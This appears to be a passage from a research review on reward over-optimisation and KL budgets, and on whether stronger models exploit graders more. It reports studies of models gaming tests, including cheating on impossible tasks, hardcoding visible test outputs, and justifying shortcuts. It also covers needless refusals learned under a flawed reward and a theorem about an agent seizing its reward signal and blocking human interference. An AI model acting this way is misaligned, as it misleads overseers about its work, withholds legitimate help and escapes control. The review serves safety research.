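Two sizes are also too few to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues say a closer look might find one. They add that their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and that their curves may no longer hold once models can. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) nevertheless cite the result in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* as one reason for running all their experiments on a single policy with 410 million parameters.

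### What equal KL makes equal

Comparing the two policies makes sense only because both went through the same optimisation method. KL divergence counts every change in what a model writes, including changes that don't affect any score. A model that switched from British to American spelling might add several nats of divergence on a long answer without changing its reward.

The amount of this waste depends on the method. Best-of-n sampling stays close to the reference policy, and its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning therefore took far more nats to reach its peak true reward, and more to go past it. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted true reward against the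 judge's score instead of KL divergence.

Even two reinforcement learning algorithms can differ in how far they move a model. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) got similar benchmark scores from PPO and GRPO, although GRPO moved the model much further from its starting point. A ceiling in nats tuned with one algorithm may therefore be too tight or too loose for another. The distances involved also vary widely between set-ups. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, true reward collapsed only beyond about 200 nats, which best-of-n sampling could never reach in practice.

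Within one method, the wasted share is presumably similar from run to run, so it should roughly cancel out when runs are compared. Comparing two model sizes assumes that it is also similar for both. This assumption is easier to accept for best-of-n sampling, which uses the same selection rule whatever model supplies the answers. But the usual best-of-n formula overstates the divergence when answers repeat, and a larger model may repeat answers more often if it concentrates probability on fewer of them.

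### Judges that are part of the policy

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, varied model size in training methods that have no separate judge. The best known of these is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rearranges the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to give each answer a reward. That reward is the penalty coefficient times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the answer's probability. DPO then fits the policy directly to pairs of answers that people have ranked.

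They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven penalty coefficients. They measured true quality by the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to a human-written one. Quality rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference policy. The reinforcement learning formula from 2022 fitted the results well, but a plain quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the good fit is only weak evidence for that formula in particular.

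Model size made a clear difference this time. At the same coefficients, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference policy, performed worse and began to over-optimise almost at once. The largest model was less prone to over-optimisation, and under one of the three methods it showed little or none. These results also agree with the earlier calculations for a fixed penalty per nat, in which a stronger model moves less at a given coefficient.

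This result gives only limited support to the optimistic argument, because in these methods the policy is also the judge. A larger policy therefore comes with a larger judge, and larger judges are harder to exploit even when the policy stays the same size. Consistent with this, Rafailov and colleagues found that the implicit reward depended much more strongly on answer length in the smallest model than in the other two. The experiment suggests that making both larger together is safer, but it doesn't show what happens when only the policy improves.

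### More sizes, with the judge held fixed

Hou and colleagues also found that larger policies gain less. They trained policies with 9 to 200 billion parameters against a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model. The average improvement on mathematics, programming and science tests fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. They attribute this to inaccurate reward models, though larger models also start with higher scores and so have less room to improve. They did not compare the policies at equal KL divergence or measure how much the policies exploited the reward model.

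Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did measure exploitation. They took three Qwen2.5 models that had already been post-trained, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and trained them further on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Each question had a rubric, which is a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini marked as met. A panel of three stronger models from three different companies then marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

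The measure of exploitation covers only criteria that the judge marks as met at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. It is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members reject. The share began near 39% for all three policies and rose by about 25 percentage points during training, so the proportion of apparent progress that was false was much the same at every model size.

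Larger policies still did better overall. The judge's scores converged to similar levels for all three policies, but the panel's scores were higher for the larger ones, so they finished with a smaller gap between the two scores. The panel's scores also did not peak consistently earlier for larger policies. They peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy, step 200 for the 14-billion one and step 400, the last checkpoint, for the 32-billion one.

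This evidence is limited because Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once and kept the penalty coefficient equal (at 0.01), not the divergence. The panel also marks against the rubric, so it can't detect flaws in the rubric. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter policy with a much better judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the medical questions when it had the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers covered more material but were longer and less accurate.

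The exploits also required no sophisticated strategy. The most common, about a third of the total in the 7-billion-parameter runs, was an answer that met one part of a two-part criterion and got credit for both. A policy can come across these grading errors just by writing more, so a larger policy has no obvious advantage in finding them.

The strongest evidence against size independence comes from an experiment on creative writing. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 policies of four sizes against 4-billion-parameter judges, using a version of DPO in which a separate judge compares pairs of newly generated stories. One kind of judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing, and the other gave only its choice. As a stand-in for true quality, they used the scores of a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which stories Reddit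 users had voted for.

With the answer-only judge, larger policies scored higher. With the reasoning judge, the largest policy reached the highest peak but began to decline much earlier than the others. The last column of the table shows how much higher each policy's peak was with the answer-only judge, in points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings.

| Policy size | Peak with the reasoning judge | Advantage of the answer-only judge |
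|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Near the end (about step 460) | −35 |
| 1.7 billion | Near the end (about step 460) | 113 |
| 4 billion | About step 320 | 135 |
| 8 billion | About step 130 | 302 |

The reasoning judge's disadvantage seems to grow with policy size, although the difference for the smallest policy is within the margin of error. Raychev and colleagues suggest this may be because larger policies exploit the judge's weaknesses sooner. That would matter most to developers who use a fixed run length.

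However, the comparison is by training step. The 8-billion-parameter policy may have declined first because it had moved further from its starting point by step 130, in which case a KL ceiling would have stopped it earlier too. The answer-only judge may also have had faults that the 32-billion-parameter model shared, since that model came from the same family and also answered without reasoning. In one of the 4-billion-parameter runs, 94% of the answer-only stories at the peak opened with the same line. When a different, larger model compared the best stories from the two kinds of judge, it chose the answer-only ones in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. The smooth progress under the answer-only judge may therefore include exploitation that the measurement couldn't detect.

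### A better judge makes more difference than a different policy

These studies found much larger differences between judges than between policy sizes. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with a judge that agreed with the panel on 92% of medical criteria instead of 83%, the share of false progress stayed between 15% and 21% and did not rise during training. In the 2022 experiments, larger judges lowered the constant B, so true reward peaked later and higher.

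Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how large a budget a judge's training data can justify. In their model, the possible gain in true reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the budget in nats, M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge, σ is the spread of true quality and p is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further nats can't raise the limit, and they risk exploiting the judge's errors. Ten times as many comparisons raise that useful budget by at most 2.3 nats. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of truth, the predicted shape fitted the results closely, with R² between 97% and 99%.

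Aouad and colleagues used one 4-billion-parameter policy throughout. Their theorem assumes a reference policy that chooses answers without regard to quality, so it can't represent a stronger starting model. The theorem still gives developers a reason to base the budget on the judge. If they upgrade the policy but keep the same judge, nothing in this calculation justifies a larger budget.

Developers can also retrain the judge on the policy's latest answers. Wolf and colleagues did this for four rounds. Over-optimisation shrank each time but never disappeared, and it improved little after the third round. The most reliable method was to pool the comparisons from every round and restart the policy from the original fine-tuned model each time. Policies that continued from the previous round's result started far from that model, and those that had already over-optimised badly did not recover,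 even when trained against a better judge.

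## Whether stronger models find loopholes with less search

The flawed judges in those experiments mostly made errors that a model could run into just by writing more, and policies of different sizes exploited these errors about equally. The pessimistic argument is mainly about models capable enough to work out what their grader checks and aim for what it misses. In a coding experiment from 2026, a model learned to do this long before it began exploiting its tests regularly, and the smallest version hardly learned it at all. However, stronger models often exploit less when an honest solution can earn the same reward.

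### From chance to reasoning

The harm from an exploit depends on how likely it is at the start of training, how quickly training discovers it, and how much damage it causes once the model uses it. A stronger model could change any one of these without changing the others.

If training samples 256 answers at each step and finds exploits only by chance, an exploit with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any given answer first appears after about 3,900 steps on average. Many runs end long before that.

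A capable model may find a loophole sooner, because it can reason about what the tests on its code are likely to miss and try an answer that takes advantage of it. However, if the model can already do this before training starts, the starting probability of the exploit includes every line of reasoning that leads to it. Reasoning makes discovery faster than that probability implies only if the model learns something during training. For example, practice on ordinary problems might teach it what the tests check, which would make it more likely to think of a loophole even before it has been rewarded for using one.

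A hard budget caps an exploit's probability no matter how or how quickly the model finds it. But a weak model may finish training without ever finding the exploit, which leaves the probability far below the cap. Some of the safety developers have seen under a given budget may therefore come from failed search, and a model that searches better would lose that protection.

Even if a stronger model exploits its grader no more often than a weaker one, it might do more harm each time. Misconduct can also spread beyond the trained task.

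### Abrupt changes in small agents

In an early study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found that exploitation can begin suddenly as agents become more capable. They trained agents to control traffic, set pandemic restrictions, dose insulin and play an Atari game, using nine flawed proxy rewards. They varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. Five of the nine proxies led to policies with low true reward, and for four of those five, the true reward dropped abruptly at a certain model size.

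In one traffic task, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the main road, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car before it could merge, which kept traffic on the main road moving fast but left the car's passengers stuck. A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of this behavior.

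The other four proxies caused no such drop. In a version of the Atari game that rewarded survival without shooting, larger networks steered better, survived longer and usually also scored more on the true reward. So greater ability led to exploitation only when the proxy had a loophole.

These agents were not language models, and the larger ones may just have had finer control, so the study supports a link between ability and exploitation but doesn't show that the agents reasoned about a grader. The study also bears on conservatism, because Pan and colleagues tested whether distance from a trusted policy could be used to detect problematic policies. They measured how often a detector rated a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. A detector based on average distance scored 89% in one traffic task but only 45% in the pandemic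 task. As in Wahi's counterexample, distance was an unreliable guide to which policy was exploiting its reward.

### Models that learn what the tests check

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked directly for the kind of understanding that the pessimistic argument assumes. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an already post-trained model, on programming problems. They computed the reward from an incomplete set of tests with three known weaknesses and used a complete set to check whether the code worked.

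At regular points in training, the researchers showed the model a fixed collection of problems and solutions. They asked it whether each solution was correct, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and how it might pass them without solving the problem. Two other AI models scored the replies. Scores for judging correctness crossed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, scores for predicting test results at about step 47, and scores for explaining a loophole at about step 103. Sustained exploitation began only at about step 164.

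At step 40, the model's responses defended 82% of a fixed set of its exploits as correct solutions. By step 200, they defended only 14% and acknowledged that 74% were wrong. Training had made the model more likely to submit such solutions even as its responses more often identified them as failing the task.

This understanding predicted later exploitation better than the current exploitation rate did. Beigi and colleagues scored each checkpoint by the share of known exploits for which the model showed all three kinds of understanding. Some high-scoring checkpoints exploited the tests less than 5% of the time, but twenty steps later they did so 37% of the time. Low-scoring checkpoints that already exploited the tests 15% to 30% of the time reached only 25%.

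There is some causal evidence as well. When the researchers suppressed the internal activity patterns associated with this understanding, exploitation fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on a separate coding measure barely changed (61% to 59%). But the model also produced fewer partly honest solutions and more ordinary failures, so the intervention affected more than exploitation.

After the researchers repaired the reward by switching to the complete tests, exploitation fell from 40% to 3%, but the awareness score stayed at about 0.73. When they brought back the flawed tests 80 steps later, sustained exploitation returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Part of that speed may be due to the remaining 3%, which could well be higher than the untrained model's rate. Even so, a developer who takes such a model as the new reference policy has one that is much closer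 to exploiting its tests than its low exploitation rate suggests.

### A size threshold, on three points

Beigi and colleagues repeated the training with other sizes of Qwen2.5. The final exploitation rate was 8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 48% for the 7-billion model and 65% for the 14-billion model. The awareness score also rose with size, from 0.10 to 0.62 to 0.78. They describe this as a threshold. It is the clearest evidence so far that a language model needs a certain level of ability before it exploits a grader in this way.

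Three model sizes are too few to locate the threshold precisely or show whether the rise continues. The study also covers a 32-billion-parameter model, but its discussion of size gives no rate for it. Part of the rise from 7 to 14 billion may be due to instruction tuning. The 7-billion score matches the one the researchers give for a base model, while their main 14-billion model was instruction-tuned. An instruction-tuned 7-billion Qwen model scored 0.74, nearly as high as the 14-billion model. The jump from 1.5 to 7 billion is too large for instruction tuning to explain.

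A model can also understand a loophole without using it. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B had the highest awareness score in this comparison, 0.82, but exploited the tests only 48% of the time, less than the other instruction-tuned models of similar size. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training partly held the behaviour back.

### When no honest answer can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) compared finished models on tasks that models could pass only by cheating. They altered the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, then told the models to follow the instructions. More capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the best performer on the original tasks, cheated on 76% of one set of large software tasks.

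Anthropic's models were an exception, since Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cheating also depended heavily on the kind of task. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of a set of shorter programming puzzles with the same kind of altered test.

The wording of the instructions mattered even more. In another version of the puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loosely worded prompt and 1% with a strict one that told it to stop and report flawed tests. If GPT-5 were the reference policy, making cheating certain would take 0.08 nats with the loose prompt and 4.6 with the strict one. A budget of 1 nat would therefore do nothing to limit cheating with the loose prompt but would limit it substantially with the strict one. Models also cheated less when they could flag a problem for a person and stop. On the large software tasks, this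 option reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9%.

Models cheated more often on the impossible versions of tasks that were originally easy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that on hard tasks even a shortcut may require a good understanding of the code. This fits the pessimistic argument, since a stronger model would find more tasks easy enough to cheat on.

More recent Claude models have cheated less on tests of this kind. *Section 4a* and *Reward Hacking*, two pages of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report published with the model), give these rates for impossible tasks:

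| Task and instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no warning | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer use, neutral instructions | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Computer use, told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview had the lower rate in every row. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) from September introduces two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, but the comparison still shows that a company can release a stronger model that cheats less.

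These rates are still very high for a KL budget to guard against. If a model already cheats on 20% of impossible coding tasks, making it cheat on all of them takes only 1.6 nats per task. A reference policy like this offers little protection on tasks with no honest solution, and developers don't always know which tasks those are.

### When honest work can pass

Most real tasks have an honest solution, and a stronger model is more likely to find it. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. The gap between the two pass rates measures how much the visible score overstates the quality of the program.

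Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but the stronger models passed more of the hidden ones, so they had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores. No model closed the gap completely. Strength here means the score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge and a crude measure of programming ability. In a separate comparison of agents, Claude Code had gaps of about 43 to 48 percentage points under three ways of searching for a better program.

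This supports the optimistic argument, though through a different mechanism from the one Beigi and colleagues studied. Deliberate exploits were rare, and most of the gap came from programs whose parts worked separately but not together. These programs still count as exploits, but a weak model produces them by failing to finish the task, without searching for a loophole.

In one case where search did find a loophole, an agent asked to write a compiler produced a program that just stored the expected results of the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure ranked programs by visible score, so it discarded the real compiler for the fake. Longer searches did not reliably shrink the gap between visible and hidden scores,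 and in several settings the worst gaps grew.

### Larger models that over-refused less

The clearest evidence from training that exploitation can fall with model size comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026). In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, they trained Qwen3-VL-Instruct models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward depended only on whether the model refused and on the form of its answer. Another also depended on how the wording compared with a reference answer. The table gives the share of answers that a much larger model judged to be reward hacking, such as needless refusals or stock phrases.

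| Model size | Reward ignores what the answer says | Reward compares it with a reference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

The scoring rule may explain why size helped. Under the simpler reward, refusing earned 3 points on a risky question and lost 1.5 on a harmless one, while answering lost 3 on a risky question and earned 1.5 on a harmless one. Refusing therefore scores better on average whenever the chance that a question is risky is above one third. In the training data, 36% of questions were risky, so a model that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would score best by refusing everything. A larger model that recognises risk more reliably can score higher by answering the harmless questions.

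However, the simpler reward gave almost no incentive for useful answers, and increasing the model's size did not fix that. Even at 32 billion parameters, 54.9% of the model's answers were worse than those it gave before reinforcement learning.

As with the coding agents, discovery hardly matters in this experiment, because any instruction-tuned model can already refuse. Yao and colleagues also used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.04 at every model size. Under a fixed coefficient, a stronger model tends to move less if it starts with better behaviour, so the comparison between sizes might have come out differently under a fixed KL ceiling.

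The benefit of size also depended on the training algorithm. One stress test gave a large reward for one exact refusal phrase. With the DAPO algorithm, the 2-billion-parameter model hacked 67.2% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter model 45.5%. With RLOO, the rate stayed at 67% to 68% at every size tested.

### What starting probabilities can forecast

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that how often a starting model exploits its grader is not a good predictor of how soon exploitation will take over in training. They collected 325 training runs with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, using programming problems with one of two loopholes. They counted exploitation as having taken over once at least half of the sampled answers were exploits.

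A higher initial rate of exploitation did not necessarily lead to an earlier takeover. Runs from the same starting model could also differ widely when the learning rate, order of problems or number of answers per problem changed, and even repeats of the same recipe varied. Sampling more answers per problem sped up the takeover, as expected if a rare exploit must appear before training can reinforce it.

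An exploit's growth rate can matter more than its starting probability. Suppose that, once discovered, an exploit's odds grow by 10% at every step. If it starts at one in a million, it becomes more likely than not after 145 steps. An exploit that starts a thousand times higher, at one in a thousand, takes almost as long (142 steps) if its odds grow by 5% per step.

Averages across problems can also mislead. Suppose a model writes correct code 50% of the time on an easy programming problem and 0.01% of the time on a hard one, and exploits the tests 0.1% of the time on both. On average, correct answers are 250 times as common as exploits, which looks safe. But if the model is then trained with a pass/fail reward until every answer passes, and the ratio of correct answers to exploits on each problem stays the same, exploits make up 0.2% of answers to the easy problem and 91% of answers to the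 hard one, or about 46% overall.

Deng and colleagues similarly found that exploits took over earlier when training started with easy problems than with many other orders. They suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in the run, when few correct answers compete with the exploits.

Their own forecasts come from a simulator that tracks how likely each problem is to produce a correct answer, an exploit or something else. In simplified form, each training step updates these probabilities by the rule

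new probability ∝ α · old probability + β.

The factor α strengthens or weakens behaviour the model already shows on a problem, and β adds the influence of the answers it has just given to other problems. Both depend on the answers sampled at that step. Because of β, an exploit that succeeds on one problem can become more likely on another where it has never appeared, so the model does not have to discover it separately on each problem.

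Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the median time of takeover for eight recipes on the larger one. The predictions were off by 11% on average, compared with 24% for estimates from five real runs of each recipe. They then used the simulator to choose the order of problems, which delayed the takeover in real training by an average of 97% compared with more standard orders.

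The simulator needs the larger model's initial behaviour on each problem but takes its rules of learning from the smaller model. In this range, size therefore seems to matter mainly because it affects a model's initial behaviour. This is some evidence against larger models having a special ability to discover loopholes, but it is limited because four billion parameters is small and the researchers had switched off the models' thinking mode, which left the larger model little opportunity to reason about its tests. A model with 0.6 billion parameters learned to exploit these simpler loopholes, so the threshold in the Qwen2.5 experiment is not a general minimum.

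Whatever happens during training, an exploit's starting probability still determines how likely it can become under a hard budget, but that probability is difficult to measure. For one of the loopholes, Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers per problem before training. If an exploit never appears in that many answers, its probability could still be as high as 0.3%, and making it certain would then take only 5.8 nats. Its probability could also be a thousand times lower, which would add 6.9 nats. The test can't distinguish these cases, and its estimate applies only to the prompts sampled.

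### Size, training and distance

Comparisons between released models can't isolate the effect of strength, because companies change the training as well as the size. This applies both to the rise in exploitation with capability in ImpossibleBench and to the fall in SpecBench and Anthropic's system card. Results also depend on the tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats reported cases of leading models exploiting their tests as examples from particular tasks and set-ups, not as estimates of how common the behaviour is.

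*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) shows how much training can matter. In tests of 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, DeepSeek-V3 took the shortcuts 0.6% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Zero 13.9%. Both come from the same base model, so the difference reflects reinforcement learning, not size. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the more capable models tested, never took them. In 72% of the cases where a model did exploit a task, its reasoning explicitly justified the shortcut, often as legitimate problem-solving, so the model wasn't just taking it by accident.

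None of these studies tests models of different strengths under the same hard budget. Among the training experiments, Yao and colleagues used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.04, and Deng and colleagues usually used 0.001 and sometimes 0.01. These settings penalize divergence without capping it. Pan and colleagues and Beigi and colleagues describe no KL limit. The other studies tested finished models, so no limit applied during the test. Some of the larger models may therefore have exploited their graders more because they had moved further from their starting points.

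Harder work may also cancel out the advantage of a stronger model. Thaman found that models with almost no exploits on standard tasks exploited more often on harder versions, where honest solutions were more difficult to find. In SpecBench, the gap in the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. Developers tend to give stronger models longer and harder tasks, so a lower exploit rate on last year's tasks may not carry over to the tasks a stronger model is given.

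## Whether a better predictor is a safer reference policy

Harder tasks also take a model into situations that its training data did not cover. Cohen and colleagues argue that more accurate imitation of trusted people does not make a reference policy safe enough in such situations for developers to loosen the budget as base models improve. They prove that, for an idealised imitator, the largest safe budget hardly grows, however much human behaviour the imitator has learned from. That is a reason not to loosen the budget, but much weaker evidence that an unchanged budget becomes riskier.

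### Close to the base model, far from the person

A two-outcome example illustrates their first point. Suppose a trusted person never takes some harmful action, and the base model takes it 1% of the time. The person's divergence from the base model is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. If training leaves the model unchanged, its divergence from the base model is zero, which satisfies any budget. But its divergence from the person is infinite, because it sometimes takes an action the person never takes.

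With ordinary distances, two places that are both close to a third can't be far from each other. This follows from the triangle inequality, which KL divergence doesn't satisfy.

KL divergence depends on which policy's behaviour it is averaged over. As Lambert shows, fine-tuning on examples minimises the divergence averaged over what people did. The probability that the model gives to things people never do has little effect on that average, and reinforcement learning can then raise this probability with little increase in KL divergence.

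Better imitation does help in this example. If the person never takes the action, an imitation error of 0.01 nats per decision means that the base model gives it a probability of at most 1%, so making it certain takes at least 4.6 nats. Cutting the error to 0.0001 nats raises that minimum to 9.2 nats. But the error is an average over situations. If a situation comes up once in 10,000 decisions, the average error can be 0.0001 nats even when the error in that situation is 1 nat. The base model could then give a combined probability of 63% to things the person would never do in that situation.

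### What an imitator cannot rule out

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about unfamiliar situations of this kind. The theorem models the agent's life as a long sequence of actions and observations, in which trusted people chose the early actions. The imitator uses Bayesian reasoning to predict what those people would do next. It starts with many hypotheses, gives more weight to those that predicted the record well, and averages their predictions.

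In Solomonoff induction, each hypothesis is a computer program with a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. No computer can carry out this scheme exactly.

1. Choose an event that has never happened before. Cohen and colleagues' example of an event is that the agent's next action will probably send an email to the White House.
2. Take any hypothesis about how the people behave, and build a twin of it. The twin makes the same predictions until the event happens. After that, it predicts actions that earn close to the highest possible reward.
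3. The twin's program is longer by at most Δ bits, so its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
4. Until the event happens, the two hypotheses make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative weight.
5. When the event happens, the twins together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives the high-reward behaviour at least that probability, and making it certain takes at most Δ · ln 2 nats.

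The extra length is

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d,

where K stands for the length of the shortest program that computes something. U is the reward function, E is the event, v is the level of reward to reach, and ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far. The constant d covers the code that joins the parts together.

If Δ were 20 bits, the high-reward behaviour would have a probability of at least one in a million and would need at most 13.9 nats of the budget. Cohen and colleagues describe d as small, but it has to cover a search procedure and Bayes' rule, and K(v·ξ) is hard to estimate. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats, far more than anyone would allow for a single answer, although per-answer allowances can add up to that much over an agent's lifetime.

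The agent can also wait to use its budget. Copying the base model uses none of it, so under a lifetime limit the agent can save the whole budget for the first simple event that has no precedent.

The theorem shows that a policy with nearly the highest possible reward exists within the budget. Such a policy causes harm only if training finds it and a reward that high is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent capable enough to take control of its own reward signal and stop people from interfering. The bound would be the same even if the people the agent learned from would never do this.

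### More data barely raises the safe budget

The bound doesn't include the amount of training data. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already happened, and an event that has already happened can't separate a hypothesis from its twin. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest thing that happened for the first time in your second month of life. The recent one is probably more complicated, but new things still happen.

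They prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. It therefore grows more slowly than the logarithm of the amount of data, or even the logarithm of that logarithm.

The proof uses events of the form "step T has arrived". Some enormous numbers, such as 10 to the power of a billion, have short descriptions, so there is always a simple date ahead. That date might be far beyond the lifetime of any real agent, which makes the result seem less practical than it is. If the agent acts for as many steps as its training record contains, its total step count must reach a power of two along the way, and that number can be described by its exponent alone. After a billion steps, the next power of two is 2^30, whose exponent takes 5 bits to write. After a trillion, it is 2^40, whose exponent takes 6 bits.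 A thousand times more data therefore lengthens the description by about one bit and raises this bound on the safe budget by about 0.7 nats.

This is a problem for a developer who wants to loosen the budget. But it doesn't support the pessimistic argument about a fixed budget, because in the theorem more data never reduces how much of the budget the high-reward behaviour uses.

A different kind of improvement might let simple but inhuman behaviour use less of the conservatism budget. A weak predictor may be unable to represent the twin hypotheses, and may therefore give such behaviour less probability than an ideal predictor would. If stronger models come closer to the ideal, they could give it more. Cohen and colleagues advise developers not to aim for ideal Bayesian imitation in a policy that is supposed to restrain a goal-directed agent.

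### A teacher rewarded for cheerful students

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in the base model Mixtral-8x7B. A trained agent played the teacher in a conversation, and the base model wrote the student's replies. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive those replies were, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. The reference policy was the same base model writing the teacher's lines.

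The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a value that worked. Once the agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty large enough to do so kept the agent from learning anything. The three-behaviour example doesn't capture this practical difficulty with fixed coefficients. The researchers then built a hard budget into the agent's network, totalling 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation.

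With a budget of 20 nats, the teachers learned to say almost nothing. The student then said nothing, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, which earned 0.5. The teachers also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more of these replies into a conversation. With 10 nats, they could not guarantee silence, but they used most of their budget making it more likely.

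Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. After that, the base model gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent added very little divergence. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation and kept the same total budget, the average divergence per token halved, but the teachers' behaviour was no closer to the base model's. The 10-nat teachers were silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat teachers were silent more often.

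GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the less optimised teacher of the two.

| Less optimised teacher | More optimised teacher | Judged better | Judged more complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model | 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats | 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Even 10 nats of optimisation left the teacher worse than no optimisation. These figures come from only a few runs, three with 20 nats and four with 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little.

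Ten nats are enough to raise a behaviour's probability from about one in 22,000 to certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent ended up further from human text than from the base model, much as in the coin example. However, they guessed at this frequency rather than counting conversations.

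The experiment used only one base model, so it doesn't show whether silence takes more or fewer nats in a stronger one. Nobody seems to have repeated it across a range of models. Silence may take fewer nats in a stronger model, because a better predictor picks up a pattern faster. Suppose a weak model gives each empty reply a 5% chance, whatever came before. Ten empty replies in a row then take 30 nats. If a stronger model gives the first two a 5% chance each and every later one 95%, all ten take only 6.4 nats. Even if it gave the first two only 0.1% each, the total would be 14.2 nats.

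### From ideal predictors to language models

How much of the theorem applies to real systems depends on how closely they resemble Solomonoff induction. Cohen and colleagues cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalise well because they approximate Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites more recent studies of this preference.

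A budget is a specific number of nats, so the size of the constants matters, and a general resemblance doesn't determine it. The online essay *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* defends the use of AIXI, an ideal agent that maximises reward and predicts by Solomonoff induction. But a reply in the discussion below it concedes that statements about AIXI hold for real systems only in the limit, if at all, so the only guarantees likely to carry over are those that still hold when constant factors change. Because Δ includes an unknown constant, a developer can't use the theorem to determine whether 10 nats is safe for a given model.

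The trained agent may not resemble the ideal either. AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that draws on Cohen's work, believes that agents trained by reinforcement learning over long horizons become more like AIXI as they grow more powerful, though it says the claim needs more rigour. A commenter on its announcement saw little reason to expect this from current methods, which combine pre-training with separate episodes of reinforcement learning and a fairly secure reward. An agent trained that way would usually gain nothing by waiting for an unprecedented event, because its episode would end first. This objection will weaken if developers train agents continuously on very long tasks.

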